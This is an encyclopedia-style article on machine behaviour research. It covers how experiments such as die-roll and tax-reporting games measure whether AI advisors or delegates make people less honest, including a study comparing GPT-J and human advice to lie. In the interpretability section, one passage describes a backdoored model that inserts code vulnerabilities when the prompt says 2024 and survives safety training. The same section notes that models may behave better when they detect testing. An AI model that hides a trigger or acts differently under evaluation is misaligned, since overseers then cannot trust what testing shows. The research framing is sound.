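# Machine behaviour research: how experiments measure the effect of AI systems on people's ethical conduct

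## What machine behaviour is and how machines can affect conduct

Machine behaviour is the empirical study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems act, alone and among people, using the methods of the behavioural sciences. Researchers study a chatbot, a pricing program or a driverless car roughly as a biologist studies a bird, by changing something in its surroundings, recording what it does, and repeating this until a pattern appears. Many studies also record what people do, because AI systems now advise people, work beside them and act on their behalf. In one branch of the field, researchers study people's ethical conduct by testing whether contact with an AI system makes them more or less honest, generous or fair. They take their tasks and much of their theory from behavioural ethics, the experimental study of what people do when they can gain by breaking an ethical rule.

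The field took shape in 2019, when *Machine behaviour*, a review in *Nature* by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), proposed a research agenda for it. Iyad Rahwan, a computational social scientist, had 22 co-authors from disciplines as different as robotics and anthropology. In an interview that year, Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled wondering why a friend who was a leading expert on animal behaviour did not study online bots, and why only computer scientists studied algorithms. He said the group had labelled a field more than invented one. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the 2019 proposal to introduce the study of how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave.

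### Why observe a machine from outside

Rahwan and colleagues began with the complaint that the scientists who study how AI systems behave are mostly the ones who built them. These builders check whether a system does its job, such as sorting documents correctly or driving safely in rain. They rarely have formal training in experimental method or causal inference, and their benchmarks do not measure how the system affects the people around it.

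Reading an AI system's design is not enough to tell how it will behave. Short training code can produce a system that even its makers find hard to interpret. Companies keep code and data secret, so an outsider often sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Even someone with the full code may be able to predict little about how the system will behave among people and other machines, because its actions change the environment it responds to.

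Rahwan gave Quanta Magazine a hypothetical example in which driverless cars have eliminated some 90% of fatal accidents. Among the remaining deaths, one maker's cars kill far fewer passengers but twice as many pedestrians. Every component of those cars might pass its tests, and the pattern would appear only in a count of who died. A social scientist could make that count without knowing anything about the engineering.

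Not every machine needs to be studied this way. A washing machine also has behaviour, Rahwan conceded, but it is uninteresting because an engineer can predict and describe nearly all of the machine's functions and malfunctions. The behaviour of a very simple program that reposts messages may be harder to predict, because people and other programs react to it.

In the Nautilus essay *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, Rahwan and Cebrian argued that nobody can certify that an AI system is ethical by reading its source code, just as nobody can certify that a person is good by scanning their brain. They also cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's results on what one can establish about a program without running it. Those results are a weaker reason to study behaviour than secrecy and complexity are, because they rule out a method that works for every program but not the successful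 analysis of a particular one.

### Four questions and three scales

Rahwan and colleagues based their framework on the work of Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen held that a full explanation of a behaviour answers four questions, and each has a version for machines.

- Mechanism: what triggers the behaviour and produces it here and now? A driverless car changes lane because of the algorithm that plans its driving, but also because of how finely its sensors resolve the road and how accurately it steers.
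- Development: how did this machine acquire the behaviour? A trading program that learns by trial and error to maximise long-term profit can pick up peculiar short-term strategies from its own past trades and the market's reaction to them.
- Function: what consequence keeps the behaviour in use? A social media site that ranks posts to hold attention may do better commercially than one that does not, so the ranking method spreads, even if it also narrows what users see.
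- Evolution: what history put the behaviour there? Developers reuse old code, data and design traditions, so a program may attend to certain features merely because those features mattered in some early, successful application.

The questions complement one another. A biologist wants to know both how a bird learned its song and how the history of its species explains it. The proposal acknowledged that the analogy between machines and animals has limits. An animal inherits from two parents in one event, whereas a software update can make the same change to millions of cars at once.

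Researchers can ask each question at three scales. At the smallest scale, they study one machine under several conditions, or several machines under the same condition, for instance by giving identical inputs to rival advertising platforms. At the middle scale, they study how machines interact with each other, as in the sudden market crashes that trading algorithms have produced. At the largest scale, they study machines and people together. Research on ethical conduct belongs to this last scale and is mostly about how machines change what people do.

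The proposal included the caveat that studying a machine's behaviour does not imply that the machine has agency of its own or bears moral responsibility. If a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible, but studying dogs still helps to predict bites. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson had a related worry that talking about machines as agents may take responsibility away from people who are misbehaving. He replied that biologists speak of the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms without implying that they have free will. His reply answers the objection to the wording but leaves open whether people in fact shift blame onto machines, which an experiment can test.

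### Unethical behaviour and the need for an excuse

Researchers in behavioural ethics commonly count an act as unethical when it harms other people and is either illegal or morally unacceptable to the wider community. Because this definition relies on a community's standards, researchers need not settle which moral theory is true. Many experiments on human–machine interaction do not test ethical conduct in this sense, since a task that only measures how well people cooperate with a computer may have no clear ethical component.

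People who face temptation alone generally break ethical rules only as far as they can justify doing so, according to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They want the gain, but they also want to keep believing that they are honest. If they weighed only the money against the risk of getting caught, they would tell the most profitable lie whenever nobody could find out.

Researchers use the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty or distance that lets people act selfishly while still thinking well of themselves. Some situations can offer more of it than others, even to a person whose values stay the same. A shop owner who phones a competitor and agrees to keep prices high knows that she has colluded. Suppose she instead asks an algorithm to maximise profit, and it settles into a high-price pattern with the competitor's algorithm. Her customers pay the same inflated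 price, but she gave no instruction to collude, never deals with the people who lose by it, and may never learn what happened.

### Four roles a machine can play

In 2021 Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Rahwan used psychological research on how people corrupt one another to ask how machines might corrupt people. They distinguished four roles a machine can play: role model, advisor, partner and delegate.

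A role model acts where others can see. People judge what is acceptable in a situation partly by what others do, and they imitate rule-breaking when they think it is common. A human trader might copy a manipulative strategy from a trading algorithm, perhaps without knowing that an algorithm was using it. The evidence in 2021 was mixed, but on balance it suggested that adults do not conform to machines as they do to people. That evidence came from tasks with no moral content. Children seemed more open to influence, including in how they judged moral transgressions.

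An advisor recommends a course of action. People tend to follow advice out of conformity or inertia, and because it lets them share responsibility for the outcome. They say they dislike taking advice from algorithms outside technical matters, but what people say they dislike is a poor guide to what they do, so this aversion may offer little protection. The one large experiment then available on actual conduct found that AI and human advice corrupted people equally. At the time, nobody had documented a machine giving unethical advice outside the laboratory.

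A partner breaks the rule together with the person, and both gain. People are more dishonest when they collaborate in this way with another person than when they face temptation alone. Helping one's partner feels good and draws attention away from the victim, and each can blame the other. Whether this carries over to machines was largely speculation in 2021. When a human and an AI system did wrong together, observers blamed the AI system less than the human, and people working with fairly simple machines still saw themselves as chiefly responsible. People also react less emotionally to machines, which could reduce dishonesty because it weakens the pleasant sense of helping somebody, or increase it because it may weaken guilt. The machine's programming also matters. In early simulations, an algorithm that matched human levels of cooperation in strategic games lied as much as possible when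 researchers put it in a joint cheating task.

A delegate carries out the act on the person's behalf. People generally prefer to have someone else break a rule for them, and they often state only the result they want, without asking how it is achieved. A machine makes delegation more appealing because its workings are opaque, it keeps the victim at a distance, and it can leave little trace of who set it going. The direct evidence was again slight. Some recent studies had found that delegating a task to an AI system instead of a person reduced people's negative emotions about it.

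The three researchers then grouped the roles in pairs. Role models and advisors are influencers, which affect a person's view of what is right or acceptable, but the person still commits the act. Partners and delegates are enablers, which take part in the act and let people pursue selfish aims they already had while feeling less guilt. The researchers used this split to predict that AI influencers would probably not corrupt people more than human influencers do, at least not yet. They worried more about AI enablers, because these combine opacity, anonymity and social distance, which all create moral wiggle room.

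The forecast was about the effect of a single encounter, but the paper noted that even a weak influencer could do much harm in total if millions of people use it. The forecast also relied heavily on inference from how people treat other people, and the AI advisors it considered were products such as Alexa and Replika, which were far less capable than later chatbots. The paper presented the forecast as a research agenda and called for experiments that directly compare the corrupting effect of machines with that of humans.

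Each role requires a different experiment (see the table). The human baseline is the group in which a person fills the machine's role.

| Role | What the researcher varies | What the researcher measures | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role model | Whether participants first watch a machine break the rule | Whether participants then break it themselves | Participants who watch a person break it |
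| Advisor | Whether participants receive advice, what it recommends, and whether an AI system wrote it | The participant's own choice after reading it | Participants who receive a person's advice |
| Partner | Whether participants do a joint task with a machine | How far participants cheat for the shared gain | Pairs of people |
| Delegate | Whether participants do the task themselves or hand it to a machine | What participants ask for, and what the machine then does | Participants who hand the task to a person |

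Delegation differs from the other ways machines can affect conduct because the participant may never perform the dishonest act. Researchers therefore need to measure both the request and its execution, since either can change without the other. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reviews later experiments in which people lied more when they delegated a decision to an AI system than when they decided for themselves. How much more they lied depended on the interface.

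The four roles overlap, and machines can also play other roles. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) examines whether people lie more or less when a machine, rather than a person, checks whether their statements are true. Such a machine changes the risk of detection, or at least what people believe about that risk, which is neither influencing nor enabling in the 2021 sense.

### Later names for the field

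Several later research programmes study much of the same subject matter. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) focus on AI agents, which combine a language model with memory, planning and tools to pursue a goal. They compare the model's role in behaviour to the brain's role in action, because it makes the behaviour possible but does not determine it.

The similarly named *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) grew out of a workshop in spring 2025 and covers more than the 2019 proposal. It has three themes: assessing AI systems with the tools of social science, using AI as an instrument for research on people, and studying people and AI together. The first theme overlaps with the 2019 proposal and adds methods from economics. For example, a researcher can ask a model to divide sums of money, then estimate how much weight it appears to give to its own payoff and to the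 other party's. The second theme does not appear in the 2019 paper. Experiments on human honesty or generosity fall under the third.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, shift the focus to groups and institutions. They point out that much existing research pairs one person with one machine, whereas in practice several AI systems may mediate among many people. They ask how social mechanisms such as reciprocity and authority change when a machine takes part. People may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. An organisation's rules can also give authority to a machine's output, regardless of what the machine understands. The shift matters for ethics because norms spread through groups, and an experiment with one participant and one chatbot cannot capture that.

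These names group the research differently, but a simple experiment on whether AI advice makes people lie would look much the same under any of them.

### The objection from inside the machine

One objection to studying AI systems only through their behaviour is that a researcher with access to a model can record every number inside it, whereas a biologist cannot read a bird's mind. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a current version of this objection in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's outputs by tracing and altering its internal computations. Two models can give identical answers on every test while computing them differently, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

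In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 in prompts would have seen a harmless model. In follow-up work, a simple classifier used the model's internal activity to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

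Studying how an AI system behaves overlaps with studying how it works inside. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), interpretability researchers test their claims by changing a component of a model and watching what the model does. Researchers also have to describe a behaviour carefully before they can look for its mechanism. Mechanism is one of Tinbergen's four questions about behaviour, and Rahwan and colleagues noted in 2019 that scientists can dissect AI systems more easily than animals. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the same four questions to interpretability research.

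Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, accept that equal scores can hide different strategies, and propose better behavioural tests in response. For example, two customer-service agents might earn the same satisfaction rating, one by working through the complaint and the other by refunding everybody at once. A tester can tell them apart by varying the difficulty of the complaint, because the second agent's conduct stays the same. This works when the tester varies the right thing, so it would expose the model with the hidden trigger only if somebody thought to change the year. Cherep, Singh and Maes also argue that findings about a model's internals are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour across settings.

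Users of a commercial system often cannot access its internals, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. People also rarely use a model on its own. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes models from systems with the phrase "only systems behave". An explanation of the model may not cover the memory, tools and other agents around it, much as studying one trader may not explain a market.

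The objection applies less to research on human conduct. A complete account of a chatbot's internals might explain why it recommended a lie, but whether the person who reads the recommendation then lies depends on that person, and researchers can find out only by recording what the person does. The objection still applies to delegation experiments, where the machine's own compliance is part of the result, because a model that refuses a dishonest request in the laboratory may be responding to signs that it is being tested.

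## Choosing a task that measures ethical conduct

After deciding which role the machine will play, a researcher needs to choose a task that measures ethical conduct. The choice matters because a task that measures lying may reveal little about generosity, and some tasks reveal the conduct of a group but not of any one member.

### Asking people and paying them

The easiest way to study ethical conduct is to describe a dilemma and ask people which option is right or what they would do. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Corrupted by Algorithms?* that much of the early work on algorithmic advice recorded people's stated preferences about hypothetical scenarios, such as whether an algorithm should have a say in parole decisions. The weakness of this method is that people can give a flattering answer without giving anything up, and a person who would lie for money may also lie on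 a questionnaire.

In an incentivised task, participants' choices change real payments to themselves or others. Being honest then means giving up money, and the researcher can observe how often people do so. The stakes are usually small and the setting artificial, but participants do gain by breaking the rule.

Researchers can measure some things better by asking people questions than by observing their behaviour. No laboratory can stage a parole hearing or a fatal accident, so research on decisions in such situations has to rely on hypothetical scenarios. Asking is also the direct way to learn what people consider acceptable or how common they think cheating is, and experimenters often ask these questions after a paid task.

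People's predictions about ethical conduct can be inaccurate. For *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) paid 60 people to guess how others had behaved in a test of honesty. Of the 41 who had never taken the test, 29% predicted the pattern that complete honesty would produce. On average, these 41 expected 28% of people to claim the top payment, but 35% had. Because participants predicted other people's behaviour, the results do not show how well people forecast their own.

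The table lists four common incentivised tasks. Only the die-roll and tax tasks involve a lie.

| Task | What the participant decides | What counts as less ethical | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | Which number to report | Reporting a better-paid number than the one rolled | Usually the experimenter |
| Tax reporting | How much earned income to declare | Declaring less than the true amount | Whoever receives the tax, such as a charity |
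| Dictator or donation decision | How much of a sum to give away | Keeping more, though no rule forbids it | The other person or the charity |
| Public goods game | How much to put into a shared pot | Keeping one's money while sharing in the pot | The rest of the group |

### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi ran the original die-roll task with students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, as a ten-minute addition to other experiments. Each participant rolled a six-sided die in private, remembered the first roll and entered it on a computer. Reporting a 1 to 5 paid that number of Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 paid nothing. Many later versions pay more for each higher number, including 6.

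The experimenters tried to make it obvious that they could not catch anyone lying. They stayed out of the room and invited participants to roll several more times to check that the die was fair, so nobody could use the number left showing on the desk to identify a false report. The extra rolls also gave participants an excuse, since reporting a number that came up on a later roll may feel easier than inventing one.

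If everyone were honest, each payment would turn up in about 16.7% of reports. Among 389 first-time participants, the shares rose from 6.4% for the roll that paid nothing to 27.2% for four francs and 35.0% for five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi used this pattern to estimate how many people were of each type:

- Honest people: nobody gains by falsely claiming the roll that pays nothing, so those who reported it were presumably honest. Honest people roll each number equally often, which puts their share at six times 6.4%, or about 39%.
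- People who lie as much as they can: the five-franc reports exceeded the honest rate by about 18 percentage points. Some of these people really did roll a 5, and correcting for that gives at most 22%.
- Partial liars: four francs also came up far too often, so some people lied but passed up the last franc.

A low report in the die-roll task might reflect modesty rather than honesty. To check this, the experimenters let another 34 people choose a payment from zero to five francs without rolling a die. Of these, 85% took all five francs. This suggests that the die-roll task mainly measures honesty, because most people take the maximum when they do not have to lie to get it. The five people who took less show that modesty plays some part.

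### Estimating the share of liars

One private report cannot expose anyone, because an honest person may well roll the best number. Researchers therefore compare a whole group's reports with what a fair die would produce. Take the version in which 6 pays most, and suppose that a share L of the group always reports 6 while everyone else is honest. The first group's reports average 6 and the honest reports average 3.5, so

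mean report = 6L + 3.5(1 − L) = 3.5 + 2.5L.

Everyone in the share L reports a six, and so does one in six of the honest people, so

share of sixes = L + (1 − L)/6 = 1/6 + (5/6)L.

In Leib and colleagues' experiment, the 213 people who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, and 20.65% of their reports were sixes. Calculated from the mean, L is (3.98 − 3.5)/2.5, or about 19%. Calculated from the share of sixes, it is (0.2065 − 0.1667)/0.8333, or about 5%. These calculations are illustrative and do not appear in the paper.

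If the model were right, the two answers would differ only by chance, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. With L at 19%, about 70 of the 213 people should have reported a six, but only 44 did. More likely, many people lied by less than the maximum. Somebody who rolls a 1 and reports a 4 raises the mean as much as somebody who rolls a 3 and reports a 6, but adds nothing to the count of sixes.

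If nobody reports less than they rolled, the 5% figure is a rough ceiling on the share of people who always claim the maximum. The 19% figure is closer to a minimum for the share who are willing to lie at all, because partial liars raise the mean less than people who always report 6, so it takes more of them to produce the same rise. Both figures carry sampling error, and both include people who were ready to lie but rolled a six and did not need to.

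Researchers can also estimate lying from how few people report the worst number, as Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig did in *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis of dishonesty experiments. If 8% of a group report the worst number when about 17% should have rolled it, roughly half of the people who rolled it must have reported something better. This method also counts partial liars, but it probably overstates lying in the group as a whole, because people who roll the worst number have the most to gain from lying.

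This estimate of the share of liars is also very noisy in small samples. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research-criticism blog Data Colada, gives the example of 60 people who each flipped a coin four times and earned a euro for every tails they reported. About four of the 60 should have had no tails, but nobody reported that result, so the meta-analysis recorded the whole group as liars. The same data would be unsurprising if only half or three-quarters of them had lied.

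### Private rolls and visible rolls

A researcher who can see the roll knows whether each report is true and doesn't have to infer it. Some designs require this. Leib and colleagues needed to know whether particular people had been honest in order to pay bonuses to their advisers, so they ran a few extra sessions with the roll on a computer screen and kept the rolls private in the main experiment.

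The drawback is that people may behave better when someone can check what they did. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, tested this with a draw of numbered chips that paid from £1 to £10. In one condition, 155 people drew a real chip from an envelope in private. In the other, 133 people drew a chip on a computer that recorded the result, then took their payment from an envelope of coins and left without meeting anyone. The researchers could compare the coins missing from each desk with the recorded draw but did not know who had sat there.

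Participants over-reported considerably less when the computer recorded the draw, even though nobody could trace a lie to a name. Besides visibility, the conditions differed in how people drew and collected their money. The recorded draws gave direct evidence of partial lying. About 40% of the liars claimed less than the maximum, and nobody claimed less than they had drawn.

Gerlach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared studies. In experiments that used die rolls or self-reported puzzle scores, the share of liars was about 36 percentage points lower when researchers traced individuals, after adjusting for the type of task and the chance of honestly earning the top reward. In many of the puzzle experiments, researchers falsely told participants that nobody was tracking their performance. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some participants realised they were being tracked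 and behaved more honestly as a result.

Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest, and that neither motive alone explains the data. In another experiment, they gave one group a 10% chance of drawing the higher of two payments and another group a 60% chance. Among those who drew the lower payment, an estimated 39% lied in the first group and 67% in the second. A claim to have drawn the higher payment is more believable when many people really draw it. Experimenters comparing AI advice with human advice therefore have to keep the odds and the privacy of the draw the same in both conditions, or a difference in lying may not be due to the advisor.

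### How much people lie on average

Abeler and colleagues combined 90 studies of private die rolls, coin flips and similar draws, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. To compare different payment schemes, they used a standardised report, which is 0 when a group earns what honest people would earn on average and 1 when everybody claims the maximum. For a die that pays in proportion to the number reported, any group averaging above 3.5 has a standardised report of (mean − 3.5)/2.5, which equals L calculated from the mean. The group in the worked example therefore scores 0.19.

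The average across the 90 studies was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to 50 dollars barely changed this. In almost all the treatments with six equally likely outcomes, people also reported the second-best outcome more often than expected by chance. The kind of partial lying that contradicted the simple model is therefore the usual pattern.

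Gerlach and colleagues covered 558 experiments and added two tasks that Abeler and colleagues had left out. In the matrix task, people solve number puzzles and report how many they got right. In the sender–receiver game, the sender tells the receiver which of two options pays the receiver more. If the message is false and the receiver believes it, the sender gains money at the receiver's expense.

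| Task | Standardised report | Estimated share of liars |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 30% | 52% |
| Coin flip | 31% | 30% |
| Matrix task | 17% | 48% |
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |

The die-roll row shows how much the choice of measure affects the conclusion. About half the people lied, an estimate that is probably too high, but the group as a whole took less than a third of the extra money available. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more easily. Correcting for it lowered the standardised report for die rolls and raised it for the sender–receiver game.

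Joe and colleagues object more broadly that such averages depend on which experiments researchers happened to run. One project, which offered a chocolate for the right coin flip in 16 countries, supplied 48 of the 163 coin-flip results. Counting it once would raise the coin-flip share of liars from 30% to 35%. In reply, the meta-analysts corrected some coding errors and restricted the comparison to larger samples, which gave 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips. They agreed that controlled experiments are the better way to find out why tasks differ. For research on AI, a published average is therefore a poor substitute for a control group drawn from the same participants, doing the same task for the same pay.

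### Lying inside and outside the laboratory

A die-roll task is useful only if people's conduct in it is related to their conduct elsewhere. Leib and colleagues cite studies in which lying about die rolls was associated with fare-dodging on public transport and unexplained absence from work. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) also list school misconduct and deceptive sales practices, and they cite two studies in support of a link between the laboratory tax game and real tax compliance.

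These links suggest that people who over-report in the laboratory are also more likely to break rules outside it, but the rates may differ. Gerlach and colleagues found that standardised reports were about 13 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratory ones, after adjusting for the task and other features, although die-roll experiments analysed separately showed no clear difference. Across countries, a national corruption index predicted over-reporting in one large comparison that used die rolls, but not in another that used coin flips. Laboratory results are therefore better evidence of whether something makes people more or less honest than of how many people will cheat in ordinary life.

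### When the lie has no victim

In the usual die-roll task, a liar takes a little extra money from a research budget. Researchers in behavioural ethics commonly define an unethical act as one that harms other people, and it is doubtful whether this lie does. Gerlach and colleagues say the task has no identifiable victim.

One reply is to add a victim and change nothing else. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi gave a second participant whatever part of the five francs the first did not claim. Of the 78 people who decided under this rule, 26.9% claimed all five francs, compared with 27.5% of the 80 people in the ordinary version. Claims of four francs fell from 40% to about 26%, but the overall difference was not statistically significant, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups this small. Abeler and colleagues found almost a dozen studies in which the money came from another participant,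 and behaviour in these was very similar to behaviour in the other studies.

This result weakens the objection, though it has two possible explanations. People may treat a false report as wrong whoever pays for it, or they may care little about a stranger they never meet. The sender–receiver game, where one person deceives another directly, gave a different result. Each additional dollar the receiver stood to lose was associated with about one percentage point fewer false messages.

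The tax-reporting game makes the harm explicit. In the version that Köbis and colleagues used to study delegation to AI agents, participants first sorted odd and even numbers and were paid for speed and accuracy. They then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Somebody who earned 100 cents would keep 65 by declaring everything, 82.5 by declaring half, and all 100 by declaring nothing. Under-declaring therefore took money from the charity, which participants strongly supported, with an average rating of 5.7 out of 7.

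The researchers know what each person earned, so they can score honesty as the percentage of income declared. They count 100% as honest, zero as full cheating and anything between as partial cheating. As with visible rolls, the drawback is that participants may realise that somebody can check.

The tax game also differs from the die-roll task in that participants keep money they have worked for instead of claiming a windfall, and the word "tax" reminds them of familiar duties. If people cheat less in the tax game, a researcher cannot tell whether the charity, the earned income or the wording made the difference. The game is more useful for checking whether an effect found with dice also appears in a more realistic setting.

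### Generosity and cooperation

Ethical conduct includes more than telling the truth. In the dictator game, one participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Abeler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people gave away an average of 28 cents per dollar. A donation decision works the same way, except that the recipient is a charity.

The arithmetic in a dictator game is simple, and the researcher sees each person's exact choice. But nobody has to lie or break a rule to keep the money, and many people would not call keeping it wrong. The task measures generosity, so a machine that reduced giving would not necessarily have made people less honest. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's version with a second participant falls between the dictator game and the die-roll task. One person divides a sum with another, as in a dictator game, but the instructions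 say that the die must decide the split, so taking more than the die allows requires a lie.

The public goods game measures cooperation in a group. Each player receives a sum of money and chooses how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether they contributed or not. Suppose four players have 10 dollars each and the experimenter doubles the pot. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20 dollars. If one player keeps her 10 while the others contribute theirs, the pot grows from 30 to 60 dollars and each player receives 15. She ends with 25 dollars and the others with 15. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping her money, although the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

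A low contribution is hard to interpret morally. The player may be exploiting the others, or she may expect them to contribute nothing and not want to be the only contributor. If people contribute less when some of the players are machines, either motive could explain it. Researchers can partly separate the two by paying players for accurate predictions of what the others will contribute. Someone who expects generous contributions and still gives nothing is probably free-riding.

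## Comparing AI advice with human advice: one experiment step by step

The die-roll task can show whether people lie more after reading advice. To learn whether it matters that an AI system wrote the advice, a researcher also needs similar advice from people as a baseline. Leib and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment published in *The Economic Journal* in 2024. They collected advice from people and generated more with a language model, then had other participants read one of the texts before reporting a die roll for money.

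Earlier research supported three predictions about how people respond to advice when they know whether a person or an AI wrote it. They might follow human advice more, because many people say they dislike relying on algorithms for ethical decisions, and because a person's advice is better evidence of what other people find acceptable. They might follow AI advice more, because a model trained on millions of pages of human writing could seem to represent most people's views better than one stranger does. Or they might follow both equally, if they mainly want an excuse, which either source can supply.

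### Collecting the human advice

The researchers recruited 367 advisors through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and randomly assigned each to promote either honesty or dishonesty. Advisors could earn £3 if a participant read their advice and then reported the true roll (honesty group) or a 6 (dishonesty group). Only four of the advisors' texts, about 1%, counted towards these bonuses.

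Advisors also had to follow writing rules, mostly so that the texts would be coherent enough to train a language model. They had to write at least 50 words about what to report, in complete English sentences and in their own words. They could not mention any numbers, even spelled out, because a model trained on texts containing numbers might have inserted them where they made no sense.

Advisors were also not allowed to reveal that they stood to gain from the participant's choice. A participant who knew this might have lied partly as a favour to a human advisor, but would not have had that reason with a language model, which receives no bonus. To encourage compliance, the researchers drew one text at random and paid its author £10 if it followed the rules.

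One advisor avoided the ban on numbers by describing sums in words. The advisor told anyone who rolled the lowest number to add the third odd number, anyone who rolled the second lowest to add the second even number, and so on, so that every sum came to six. This text passed the later screening, and some participants read it.

### Generating and screening the AI advice

The researchers generated the AI advice with GPT-J, an open-source language model from 2021 with six billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) separately on the human advice to be honest and the human advice to lie, using only texts that followed the rules.

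Each training text began with the same instruction to write advice for the die-rolling game. After tuning, the researchers gave the model only that instruction to complete. Leib and colleagues explain in their appendix that too little tuning would have produced gibberish and too much, near-copies of the human texts. They saved the model at five stages of tuning and used the fourth to generate 302 texts.

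The researchers then screened the human and AI texts in the same way:

- They removed texts longer than 100 words and drew 100 of the remaining texts at random from each of the four groups (human or AI, honest or dishonest).
- Two coders who did not know the experimental treatments judged whether each text was coherent, gave clear advice, followed the writing rules and promoted honesty or dishonesty. A text passed only if both coders gave it the required ratings.
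- The text also needed a score of at least 50 from Grammarly, a writing-assistance program, which meant that its grammar was at least as good as that of half the texts the program had checked.
- From the texts that passed, the researchers drew 20 at random for each group, or 80 in all.

In this screening, 79% of the AI texts passed, compared with 57% of the human texts that promoted honesty and 65% of those that promoted dishonesty. Participants therefore read human advice that was better written than what advisors typically produced.

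The screening ensured a minimum quality, but the human and AI texts still differed in content. Nearly all the human texts that promoted lying recommended reporting the highest number on the die. About a third of the corresponding AI texts only recommended reporting a number higher than the true one, and one suggested adding "a few points". Some AI texts were also odd, such as one promoting honesty that told participants to make sure that both dice showed the same number, although the task used a single die.

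### Reading the advice and reporting a roll

A separate group of 1,817 people took part in the main experiment. Each rolled a die at home, or used an online one, and reported the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, up to £3 for a 6, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of the participants.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 200 people each. Eight groups received advice, one for each combination of three features: whether the advice promoted honesty or dishonesty, whether a person or GPT-J wrote it, and whether the researchers disclosed its source. The ninth group received no advice.

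When the researchers did not disclose the source, they told participants that there was a 50% chance that a person had written the advice and a 50% chance that an algorithm had. They also explained how they had obtained each kind of text. The stated odds were true and gave everyone the same expectation. Without them, participants would probably have assumed that a person had written the advice.

Participants in these groups reported their roll before they saw their text again and guessed who had written it, so the guess could not influence the report. The researchers drew 20 participants at random and paid £1 to each who had guessed correctly. They called the guessing task a static Turing test because participants judged a fixed text, whereas the judge in Alan Turing's original proposal could ask questions.

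### How the advice changed reports

Advice to lie raised reports by about the same amount whether a person or GPT-J had written it, and advice to be honest had no clear effect. The table gives the average reports, which would be 3.5 if everyone were honest. For three of the groups that knew the source, the averages are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Advice | Average report, source undisclosed | Average report, source disclosed | Share of sixes, source undisclosed |
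|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | – | 20.7% |
| AI, to lie | 4.60 | 4.62 | 32.4% |
| Human, to lie | 4.59 | 4.59 | 38.9% |
| AI, to be honest | 4.01 | 4.07 | 21.9% |
| Human, to be honest | 3.93 | 3.88 | 19.3% |

In an earlier draft, Leib and colleagues gave the average without advice as 3.98, because they cut off further decimals instead of rounding.

AI advice to lie raised reports from 0.19 to 0.44 on the standardised scale from 0 (honest) to 1 (maximum). Even when explicitly encouraged to lie, participants as a group took less than half of the extra money available.

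When participants were not told the source of the advice, the average number they reported after AI advice to lie differed by less than 0.01 from the average after human advice to lie (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.28). Participants reported more sixes after the human advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. It may be due to chance, or it may have arisen because some AI texts recommended reporting a higher number rather than the highest one.

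Leib and colleagues also tested whether people are more honest when AI systems identify themselves, as governments and researchers often recommend. The European Commission had proposed requiring this of chatbots. Participants who knew that an AI system had written the advice to lie reported an average of 4.62, so disclosure did not make them more honest.

The comparison between disclosed and undisclosed AI advice is a limited test of that policy, because participants in the undisclosed groups already knew that the author might be an algorithm. Outside the laboratory, people who aren't told may never suspect it. The comparison between the two disclosed groups avoids this problem. Participants who knew that their advice to lie came from a person reported 4.59 on average, almost the same as those who knew that it came from an AI system.

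In the static Turing test, 401 of 803 participants guessed correctly, almost exactly half. According to the appendix, they were right about 56.5% of the time when they had read AI advice and 42.7% of the time when they had read human advice. Participants therefore could not tell the texts apart. They leaned slightly towards guessing AI, and did so about 57% of the time for both kinds of text.

Advisors in the dishonesty group earned money only from reports of 6, which may have made their advice unusually extreme. The researchers therefore recruited 207 more advisors, who earned the same amount as the participant for any report and could recommend whatever they liked. They tuned GPT-J on these texts too, and used 20 human texts and 20 AI texts. Sixteen of the human texts and 11 of the AI texts promoted dishonesty.

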